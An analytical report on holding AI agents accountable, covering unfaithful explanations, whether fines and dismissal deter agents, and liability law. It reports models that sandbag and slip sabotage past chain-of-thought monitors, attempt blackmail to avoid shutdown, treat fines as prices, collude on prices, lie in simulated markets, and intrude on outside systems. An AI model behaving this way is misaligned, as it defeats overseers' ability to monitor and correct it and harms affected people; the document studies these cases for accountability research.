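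The same thing happens in the kinds of decisions institutions make. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one detail, counted how often the decision changed in each direction, and checked whether the model had cited that detail as a reason.

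Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, calling it insurmountable in the rejection and outweighed by good credit in the approval. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, so a bank would still have to judge whether this one was acceptable. The bank could not have found the shift by reading one file, because each explanation is plausible on its own.

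Developers warn against relying on the chain of thought alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall, but still concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in 2025 that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

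### Asking a model about its own states

Perhaps these explanations fail because models have no access to their own workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it. To get a pattern for "all caps", for example, he took the activations produced by a text in capitals and subtracted those produced by a control text. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

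Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They did so before the injection had affected anything they wrote, so they could not have worked it out from their own text. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail and may have made up the other details they gave.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such tests show introspection. They found that models could not reliably tell whether someone had tampered with their internal states or with the input, so the models may only be noticing that something is odd. Simple classifiers that saw only the input also did as well as the models on another test that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. By contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed the hidden states while keeping the visible text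 fixed, and found that the models' reports changed too. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 overview, calls the evidence mixed.

It is more useful for a forum to know whether a model can report what it weighed in a decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on choices made by 100 invented characters. One character, for example, chose between flats and gave a random weight to each of five features, such as ceiling height. The training data included the choices but not the weights. When the models were asked in a new conversation how heavily they were weighing each feature, their answers correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 and 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation). Versions without the training scored close to zero. Training the models to report their weights accurately raised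 the correlations to about 0.75.

Models have some ability to report what they weighed, and developers can improve it. Their reports are far less accurate than one would want from a witness, though human witnesses are not fully reliable either.

### People invent reasons too

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes their best-known experiment. Shoppers chose between four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they gave other reasons and did not mention its position. Psychologists call this *confabulation*, which means giving an answer without knowing the real one and with no intention to deceive.

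People will even explain choices they never made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 study by Johansson and colleagues, who asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the pictures, and got participants' explanations for choosing the face they had rejected. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) altered participants' ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed the change in nearly 41% of trials.

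Lindsey got a similar result with Claude Opus 4.1. He inserted the word "bread" into one of its replies where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional.

But people can sometimes explain their own choices accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or films and then said how much each of nine features had mattered. The average correlation between what they said and what their choices revealed was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy judged the features' importance less accurately than the people who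 had made the choices. However, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose.

These correlations are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4o, because the tasks and scoring differ, but the pattern of failure looks similar. People seem fairly good at reporting the features they deliberately weighed, but poor at noticing influences they would not regard as reasons, such as the position of the stockings. In the loan experiment, a model failed in much the same way. The claim that people can explain themselves and machines cannot is therefore too simple a basis for keeping machines out of a role.

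The machine is easier to investigate than a human scheduler in one respect. A hospital can give its scheduling agent the same case a thousand times and change one detail, if it kept the inputs and the vendor still offers the same version of the model. It can't do that with a human scheduler, who would remember the first case.

### Whether a machine can vouch for what it says

Commitment may still set people apart from machines. A manager who tells an inquiry that she always puts emergencies first can be held to that claim. If she puts a routine operation ahead of an emergency the next month, people can ask her why, and she will lose credibility if she has no answer. Even if she partly invented the reason when she gave it, it can govern what she does afterwards.

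Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, build an argument on this, using the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom:

1. To assert something is to act, and whoever does it takes on responsibility for defending the claim with reasons.
2. Only something that others can hold responsible can do that.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
4. Therefore a machine cannot assert or testify to anything, and its output justifies a belief only if a person accepts responsibility for it.

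Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor. But the parrot does not know that red things are coloured or that they are not green, and it cannot defend the claim. Sparrow and Flenady liken an AI system's output to the squawk. They accept that a chatbot can now state many of these connections between concepts, but reply that it cannot act on them or answer for failing to do so.

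The parrot example also shows how limited the conclusion is. A doctor has good reason to believe a thermometer reading even though it isn't testimony. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, but hold that the doctor is responsible for relying on the reading. So a machine's output can still be useful as evidence despite the gap. An inquiry can treat an agent's explanation like an instrument reading and check how often such explanations have been right.

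The third premise is the weak point if we use the argument to decide whether machines can be accountable, because it assumes the answer. Sparrow and Flenady take it from a near consensus among ethicists. Their own reason for it is that responsibility makes sense only for beings whose remorse and suffering we could recognise in a face or body, which they concede is controversial. This also seems to rule out holding companies responsible, since a company has no face and feels no remorse, yet investors can hold it to what it wrote in a prospectus. Sparrow and Flenady could plausibly reply that people are responsible for the prospectus, but then the argument supports only the weaker rule that somebody must answer for a machine's decisions.

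There is a more practical reason to doubt that today's systems can commit themselves. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures did not survive a swap of the men and the women. An operator could store the reasons an agent gives and check later decisions against them, which would at least produce consistency. It would not give the agent anything to lose by breaking its word. (The philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant locate the difference in vulnerability, which is a matter for the check on sanctions.)

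If a person has to vouch for the machine, they need grounds for doing so. For Sparrow and Flenady, it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched the machine perform reliably over time, even without a complete explanation of how it works. They add that the people who rely on the machine must be able to assess what others use it for. A track record is a good reason to trust the next thousand schedules, but a poor answer to a family asking about one cancelled operation, because it shows only that such decisions are usually right.

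### What to ask for

Someone deciding whether a machine may hold a role should ask for each kind of account separately, from a source that can supply it.

The operator should keep a record of the inputs, the instructions, the exact version of the model, every action it took and, where the vendor provides it, the full chain of thought. The agent should not be able to edit this record. Without the inputs and the version, nobody can rerun the decision.

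To find out what caused a decision, the operator should change one detail at a time in realistic cases and count how often the decision changes. This requires many cases. If a detail changes four decisions in a hundred, a trial with 50 pairs of original and altered cases will show about two changes, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. The operator should start with details that nobody would offer as a reason, such as an applicant's religion, the order of the files or a note of what a senior colleague prefers.

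A named person should adopt the reasons in the justification as their own and agree to defend them. Someone should separately check whether that person understands the decision well enough to do so.

Staff can test whether an agent's explanations are hollow by reading them and then predicting its decisions in similar cases before seeing those decisions. This is a better test than fluency, which is a poor guide. If the explanations don't improve their predictions, staff have learned nothing from them about how the agent decides. There are other warning signs if the agent counts a fact against one applicant and in favour of another who is otherwise the same, drops a principle when an irrelevant detail changes, or leaves out of its final answer something its chain of thought relied on. A human official's explanations can fail the same tests, so it would be reasonable to apply them to whoever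 holds the role now before concluding that the machine is worse.

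## Checking whether sanctions have any effect on a machine

If the inquiry finds that the scheduling agent merged two patients' files, the hospital still has to decide what to do about the agent. With a human scheduler, it could threaten a penalty for the next mistake (deterrence), replace him (selection), or publicly declare that he did wrong (condemnation). A machine might respond to one of these and not to the others, so it makes sense to check each separately. Compensating the family doesn't require such a check, because somebody else can pay.

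### Whether a penalty can dissuade a machine

Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, answers that we can't. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The law mostly works by dissuasion. When a court awarded an enormous sum to a woman burned by McDonald's coffee, the aim was to make the company serve cooler coffee, and a smaller sum would not have persuaded it.
2. Prison, fines and disgrace dissuade people because humans have a deep aversion to isolation and to losing power. Other social animals share it, and even a guppy will die of stress if it is isolated from its group.
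3. Machines have no such aversion, and designers could not easily give them one.
4. Therefore the law's penalties cannot dissuade a machine.

To support the third step, Bryson imagines a robot with a bomb that goes off once the robot has been alone for five minutes. Being alone would do the robot far more damage than a few minutes of loneliness do to a person, but the bomb would not necessarily give it any motive to seek company. She asks which part of a phone would care if someone fitted the same device to it. A programmer can easily make a machine print "Don't put me in jail!", but the machine would not mind prison as a person does. She also asks what right we would have to build something that can suffer and then sell it.

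Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reply that a penalty can work on something that feels nothing. An AI agent that cannot use one software library looks for another, and if its hardware is slow, it moves the work elsewhere. A legal penalty is another such obstacle. It will change a competent agent's conduct if it sets back the agent's goal on balance and the agent learns of it while working. Arbel and colleagues point out that even *E. coli* bacteria change direction in response to nutrients and toxins.

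Arbel and colleagues would also dispute Bryson's claim that a machine minds losing something only if its designers chose to make it mind. Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. They cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to prevent shutdown. If they are right, the threat of shutdown does affect some machines, but this is little help to a board that wants its warnings to produce better work, since a machine may try to prevent the shutdown instead.

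Both sides could agree that the bomb gives the robot a motive only if the robot knows about it and has a goal that the explosion would frustrate. Researchers can then test whether a particular penalty deters a particular agent. Arbel and colleagues offer an online demonstration as evidence, where readers can change the payoffs and watch the models respond, but other researchers have run controlled experiments.

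### Fines in a simulated company

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. Each had to choose one of five toner cartridge suppliers for a purchase covered by an environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200. The cheapest without it charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the rule and the penalty for breaking it, and ran each combination 25 times.

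The penalties ranged from a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit to a $7,200 fine with a "likely" audit. Breaking the rule saved exactly $2,400, so the smallest fine could cancel the saving only if an audit was certain.

When the prompt said that the law "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. Adding the small fine cut its compliance to 34%, and the large fine brought it back to 100%. When the prompt only stated that a regulation existed, the small fine lowered compliance in half of the models. Kimi K2.5's compliance fell from 93% to 40%, and Grok 4.1 Fast's fell from 60% to 8%. Any one of these figures could be off by about ten points. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated the fine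 as a price.

These models responded to the penalty much as the building inspector in the dismissal example would, by comparing the expected loss with the gain. Setting a fine too low may therefore produce less compliance from such an agent than setting no fine. Other models hardly reacted to the penalty. When the prompt worded the rule as a command, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied in every run, with or without the small fine.

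The fine in this experiment fell on the company. It affected the models' choices because their instructions told them to keep costs down, so a penalty can influence an agent that has nothing of its own to lose. This partly answers Bryson, but the deterrent then depends on whoever writes the agent's instructions. When the prompt included a board policy that put cost first, five of the models complied at most 4% of the time, however large the fine.

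News about other companies also had a large effect. With the small fine in place, a notice that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. A notice that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance by 28 points for Grok and 41 for Nemotron 3 Super. Punishing one company can therefore deter a machine working for another, but only if the news reaches the machine. Managers hear about a colleague's dismissal whether or not the board wants them to, but a purchasing agent may have only the information its operator gives it, and an operator who profits from violations can leave out news of fines.

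### Fines and suspension in simulated markets

Another experiment, reported in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), combined several sanctions. Pairs of language models ran two competing firms, each deciding how much of two products to make. Without intervention, the firms often divided the market so that each dominated one product, and this division was severe in 50% of the 90 runs. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it.

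In a third version, software monitored the market and moved a suspected firm through a warning, a fine and finally a suspension. Each firm received a notice of its status every round and could regain good standing. Severe collusion fell to five of 90 runs (5.6%). The software never altered the firms' decisions, so the models must have changed what they did. However, the fines came with notices, advice on recovery and credits for good conduct, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the threat of losing money.

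Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the sanctions around the condition that the expected loss from a sanction must at least equal the extra profit from collusion, which is almost the same as Shapiro and Stiglitz's condition for dismissal. That condition may explain why fines did little in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for rival firms while a third acted as a warden and fined them. On a scale where 0 is the profit under full competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly, the firms scored 0.44 without the warden and 0.39 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The fines generally came to a few per cent of profits. Without the warden, nearly a fifth of the firms' profits came from pricing above the competitive level, so the fines were probably too small to make competition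 worthwhile.

The model may also have been too weak to respond sensibly. When prompted to avoid collusion and penalties, it charged an average of $1.96, slightly above the monopoly price of $1.93 and far above the competitive price of $1.47. Similar prompts worked better on GPT-5.4. A penalty will not deter an agent that cannot work out which conduct is being punished, however much the agent has to lose.

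In all of these experiments, the penalty reduced the profit or raised the costs of a firm that the model was working for, so they don't show whether an agent will behave better because it expects to be replaced. If the prospect of future consequences restrains an agent, we would expect it to behave worse when it has no future left, like a mayor in her final term. Teo (2026) tested this in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using Qwen 2.5 models in a game where players contribute to a common pool. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not stop contributing when told which round was the last. Teo also describes a study by Affonso in which 25 models did turn selfish in the last round. If an agent ignores the end of the game, it behaves better in the final round, but we have less reason to think that the threat of removal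 restrained it earlier.

### Dismissing one copy of many

A human scheduler who leaves takes her habits with her. An AI agent's habits come partly from its *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Thousands of copies can run on the same weights at once. The rest comes from what the operator adds, such as instructions, tools and stored notes. "Dismissing" the scheduling agent could therefore mean at least three things:

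- ending the copy that made the mistake and starting another
- rewriting the instructions and deleting the stored notes while keeping the same model
- withdrawing the model and using a different one.

Which of these works depends on where the fault lies. If the instructions told the agent to merge files with matching surnames, a new model with the same instructions may do the same. If the fault is in the weights, a fresh copy of the model will have it too. A new version from the same developer may not be much better, because it may keep much of what shaped the old one.

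Penalising one copy may also fail to deter the others. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. If the twins are both happy as long as either gets her way, Anna will gladly confess so that Betty can carry on. Ending one conversation with a model might likewise cost it nothing if thousands of other copies are pursuing the same goal. It would matter more if each copy cared only about finishing its own user's task. (How the law could tell such agents apart is a separate problem.)

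Copies make selection easier in one respect. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model, each copy makes 100 bookings a day, and the model makes a dangerous error once in every 10,000 bookings. A human scheduler with the same error rate and workload would make one such error every 100 days, and her employer might blame bad luck. Together, the copies would make about ten a day. If the hospitals share their records, they can spot the fault within days and remove it everywhere with a single change to the model, whereas a thousand human schedulers could not all be corrected by finding out what is wrong with one of them.

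A forum can also keep an agent in its role but give it less to do. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulated a marketplace in which merchants run by language models could make false claims and lost reputation when customers complained. One model, instructed to lie only as much as the reputation system would tolerate, misjudged the limit and lied far more, and its reputation collapsed. A system that penalised every excess complaint contained it better than one that acted only when complaints crossed a threshold, because the threshold let it keep selling between penalties. The penalties were useful even though the merchant could not adjust its conduct to them.

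### Correcting a machine instead of punishing it

According to the IBM page, nobody can ever hold a computer accountable. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, thinks this is basically backwards. He imagines a manager who fixes an employee's wrong answers by performing neurosurgery on her. That would be monstrous, but we do the equivalent to software all the time. Companies can also watch machines more closely than they could ever watch employees, and can scrap a machine when a better one comes along. Masley accepts that we cannot socially punish a computer, but he thinks punishment is a clumsy way to improve behaviour and that correction works much better.

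His main example is a Waymo driverless car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals per mile, and many of those drivers drive off before anyone can read the number plate. Waymo's name is painted on its car, and the company has a strong financial reason to fix the software after even minor bad publicity.

The pricing experiment supports Masley's view of how well correction can work. Under fines, the DeepSeek firms still scored 0.39 on the collusion scale. When the researchers instead altered the model's activations while it was reasoning, the score fell to 0.01 and the price fell to $1.49, almost the competitive level.

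However, the same technique applied in the opposite direction raised the score to 0.78. Whoever controls the model can make it more collusive as easily as less collusive, and a firm that wants higher profits has a reason to prefer the collusive version. The owner also decides what counts as misbehaviour. Waymo loses money when its cars run over cats, so its interests roughly match those of cat owners. But a retailer profits when its pricing agent keeps prices high, and its customers may never find out.

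An outsider could not have told the two versions apart by reading their reasoning either. *Collusion Risks* asked seven AI judges to rate how collusive the chains of thought were, and no judge's ratings followed the change in behaviour. So when an owner announces that a fault has been fixed, the public has to trust the owner unless outsiders can observe the results or test the system themselves. Even with access, an inspector would need to see about 3,000 decisions in a row without a certain error to be 95% confident that the agent makes it less than once in 1,000 decisions. *Collusion Risks* recommends that agents pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions, and that the tests stay off the public internet and change often so that developers cannot train models to pass them.

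Correction also leaves out the actor's explanation of itself to a forum, which Bovens regards as central to accountability. After her operation, Martha gives better answers, but she has not told anyone why the old ones were wrong, or had a chance to argue that they were right. Masley could reply that this doesn't matter as long as the errors stop, which is a good reply when the errors are in delivery routes but a poor one when a judge has sold verdicts.

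Bryson and Masley are closer in practice than their titles suggest. Bryson thinks that thorough documentation and logs can make the people who use AI easier to hold to account than people in ordinary organisations. The surveillance Masley describes is useful for the same purpose. In his own example, the company has to respond to complaints, so he mainly shows that a visible company can be accountable for its machines.

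### Blaming something that cannot be hurt

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think that correction leaves out how people become responsible. They argue that responsibility is a skill, like mountain biking, rather than a fixed trait, like lactose intolerance. People have to keep practising it, and they learn it largely from how others react to them.

Suppose a doctor's wrong diagnosis leaves her patient permanently disabled. She may not know why she missed the right one, but she still has to face the patient, whose sense of betrayal may lead her to check her guesses with colleagues more often. Blame has this effect because both of them are vulnerable. The patient depends on her care, and she can lose her reputation, her confidence and her job. The patient also owes it to her to listen to her answer. Blame can therefore be useful even when nobody could have prevented the mistake,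 because it helps make someone more careful in future.

Vallor and Vierkant argue that software cannot take part in this because it feels neither shame nor concern for the patient. Giving it better ways to explain itself would not help, since an exchange of information puts nothing at stake for the machine. They add that the people behind an automated system are often too far removed from its victims to take part either.

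The philosopher Gogoshin argued in 2021 that a machine needs only "the capacity to reliably behave according to moral norms" to count as responsible and belong to the moral community. She thought engineers could cultivate this capacity in machines without any shame or resentment. Vallor and Vierkant object that such a machine's good conduct would come entirely from its designers' understanding of moral reasons, and that the machine could not maintain the skill by itself as norms changed. They also cite a comparison with asteroids, which do not become responsible agents just because someone can steer them away from Earth.

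The asteroid comparison is a little unfair, because Gogoshin asks for reliable conduct across moral situations and an asteroid can't provide that. A better question is whether a machine can be that reliable without understanding the reasons for its rules. The results of the purchasing experiment are discouraging. When the prompt stated the rule neutrally and set a small fine, and an employee called the purchase urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one, Qwen 3.5 Flash. Most of the 12 were open-weight models of the kind companies adapt for internal use, and stronger ones may do better. But these models fail Gogoshin's test, and an institution should ask for evidence before it assumes that another model passes.

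Even if future machines respond to sanctions, the disagreement will remain. Vallor and Vierkant believe that blaming people and having them answer for their actions also builds trust, solidarity and self-understanding, so they would see a loss even if another method motivated good behaviour equally well. Whether that loss counts against a machine depends on its role. Solidarity adds more when a doctor tells a patient what went wrong than when someone chooses toner cartridges, where its value is hard to see.

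Criticism has some effect on language models. In the purchasing experiment, models that had picked an uncertified supplier often switched to a certified one when the user asked them to double-check. But a model's weights do not change during a conversation. Unlike the doctor, who applies the lesson to her next patient, the model loses it after the conversation unless the operator stores it or retrains the model.

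### What reaches a machine today

Sanctions deter some machines, mostly through the losses their owners would suffer. An institution that relies on deterrence should test the exact model it plans to use, with realistic deadlines and pressure to save money, and should word its rules as commands. For models that treat fines as prices, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amounts out of the prompt. None of this replaces the personal fear that keeps a lone building inspector honest, so when a machine does a job like hers, someone should check its work before anyone relies on it.

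Selection works on machines, and can work better than it does on people, provided that the institution replaces whatever was at fault and has an alternative ready. If 1,000 hospitals depend on one model and have no other system or trained staff to fall back on, they may keep a faulty scheduler because they cannot run their operating theatres without it. A contract that lets a hospital withdraw the agent at any time is of little use without a tested fallback.

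Condemnation does not affect the machine as it would a person who can feel ashamed. A public finding that the agent decided wrongly can still matter to the family, and people are often willing to blame a robot. But if the finding names only the agent, the family has nobody who can apologise, promise to do better or be ashamed of breaking that promise.

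## Finding the person or company that answers for a machine

The family of the patient whose operation the scheduling agent cancelled will want somebody to apologise, pay and change how the hospital books surgery. Several parties might be responsible. One company trained the model, another turned it into a scheduling agent, the hospital gave it access to the theatre diary, and an employee set it to work. But some philosophers have argued that in a case like this, nobody may be to blame.

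### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in an article about machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that nobody wrote, so its makers and operators sometimes cannot predict or control what it does.
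3. In those cases they are not responsible for what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it cannot deserve blame.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap. Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote *The Testimony Gap*, went further in 2007 and argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He added the premise that an army may kill in war only if we can justly hold somebody responsible for the deaths, and then ruled out each candidate. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes pick the wrong target, and they cannot control a system built to choose for itself. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer.

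His extra premise turns the gap into a prohibition, and it is much more plausible for killing than for most other work. Hardly anybody thinks a company may buy toner cartridges only if someone will be to blame for every bad purchase. So anyone who cites the gap as a reason to keep machines out of a role also needs to explain why that role requires somebody to blame.

### Replies to the argument

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He points out that "responsibility" covers several practices, similar to Shoemaker's three kinds, and argues that we can direct some of them at machines and others at the people around them. That works for criticising and correcting a machine, but less well for condemning one. Peter Königs is more cautious. In 2022 he challenged those who believe in the gap to say exactly when one occurs and why it would be bad, and argued that the usual worries about its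 consequences and about just war are weaker than they look.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) give the most detailed reply in *Artificial agents*. They argue that whenever blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, some human can be blamed for it. Their conditions for deserving blame are much like List's, and ignorance doesn't excuse somebody who *should* have known. If nobody meets these conditions, the harm was an accident and blame isn't fitting. In other cases, somebody is to blame indirectly, like a drunk person who can no longer control what he does but could have stopped drinking earlier.

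This casts doubt on Matthias's first premise. A hospital that knows its agent is unpredictable is often careless if it lets the agent cancel urgent operations unchecked, even if it can't predict which booking the agent will get wrong. Suppose the vendor's tests had shown that the agent sometimes merges the files of patients with the same surname, and the hospital started using it without adding a check. The hospital would then be to blame, even though nobody there knew that this patient would be affected. If no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the death was an accident, like a fatal reaction to a drug in a patient with no known allergies.

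A family may struggle to accept the word "accident" when something that looks like a decision killed their relative. John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but there is no fitting target. Even when people are at fault, their combined blame may seem too small for a death, as when ten people each made a trivial mistake.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a *control gap*, which arises when an agent has causal control over what happens but lacks the moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The scheduling agent can cancel an operation, but it cannot appreciate why cancelling this one would be terrible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a duty to close such gaps until the remaining risk is acceptable. This could mean making machines into moral agents,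 keeping meaningful human control over them, safety engineering, or social control.

Their proposal is useful to a board because it applies before anyone is hurt. But when a duty could fall on the developer, the vendor, the hospital and the regulator, each can easily leave it to the others, so somebody has to divide it up. The debate is also only about blame, which accountability in Bovens's sense does not require. Even if responsibility gaps exist, an institution can decide in advance who will explain a machine's mistakes and who will pay for them.

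### Treating the machine as a tool

Courts usually decide who is liable without waiting for philosophers to settle who is to blame. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, but that plenty of existing law applies to them. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a contract made by a company's software can bind the company even if no human reviewed it.

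The tool rule is tougher on companies than employment law in one respect. It gives them no equivalent of the defense that an employee was off on "a frolic of his own", which sometimes lets an employer escape liability.

In another respect, the law is easier on those who use software than on those who employ people. An employer normally has to pay when an employee makes a careless mistake at work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. When software makes the same mistake, there is no careless employee, so the victim usually has to show that somebody built, chose or supervised the software carelessly, or that it was a defective product. Suppose a hospital's human scheduler and its software agent each make a dangerous error once in 10,000 bookings. The hospital has to pay if the human's error was careless, but it may owe nothing for the agent's error if it tested and supervised the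 agent properly. A legislature could close this responsibility gap by making whoever uses an agent liable for its mistakes as if the agent were an employee.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on the subject. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

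Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. People often wrongly attribute that description to the airline. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had been negligent, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

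The decision does not bind other courts, and it was an easy case. The chatbot was on the airline's own site, the loss was a definite sum, and Moffatt could show the chatbot's exact answer. The tribunal did not need to find out why that answer misstated the policy. Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result.

### Barring the excuse of autonomy

California has gone further with AB 316, now section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.

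The statute in effect stops defendants from using Matthias's argument in court, but it does not make them liable. A claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, and the defendant can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was at fault. In the hospital case, the vendor could not blame the agent, but it could argue that the hospital ignored the instructions.

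### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for death, injury, property damage and some data loss, even if it was not careless.

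Victims must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, which is difficult with a system that even its makers do not fully understand. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove a defect or a causal link, a court can also presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from something within its control, such as an update.

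The family in the hospital case could benefit from all of this, but Moffatt could not because he lost only money. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who sue over carelessness, for example by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. This would have mattered most for claims against those who use AI systems but don't manufacture them, such as hospitals. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Claims over carelessness therefore depend on each country's own law.

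### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, the US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It concerns hacking only. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would cover two groups:

- Operators would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss.
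- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

The bill addresses a gap in hacking laws, which generally require somebody to have acted intentionally or knowingly. A company may not have known that its agent was breaking into a computer. Under the bill, a developer's liability depends on whether it should have guarded against the break-in, rather than on whether anyone intended it. This is close to the indirect blame that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe. For operators, the summary doesn't make clear whose recklessness counts. If the agent itself must be reckless, a court would have to decide whether software can be. Hawley's own account, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability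 Rules*, makes more sense. He wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way".

*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced the bill, but it is not law. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January, they will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in regulating AI but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. President Trump has repeatedly opposed new restrictions.

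Contracts are moving in the opposite direction. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms do not bind the family, who never signed them and can still sue the provider. But they can make the hospital, which cannot retrain the model, bear a £1 million loss that only the provider could have prevented. A hospital should therefore read this clause before it signs.

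### Who answered for the incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents entered the systems of outside organisations without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Australian government site with statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. These cases are a good test of the rules because OpenAI built and ran the agents and acknowledged that they were its own, so nobody had to trace responsibility through a long chain of companies.

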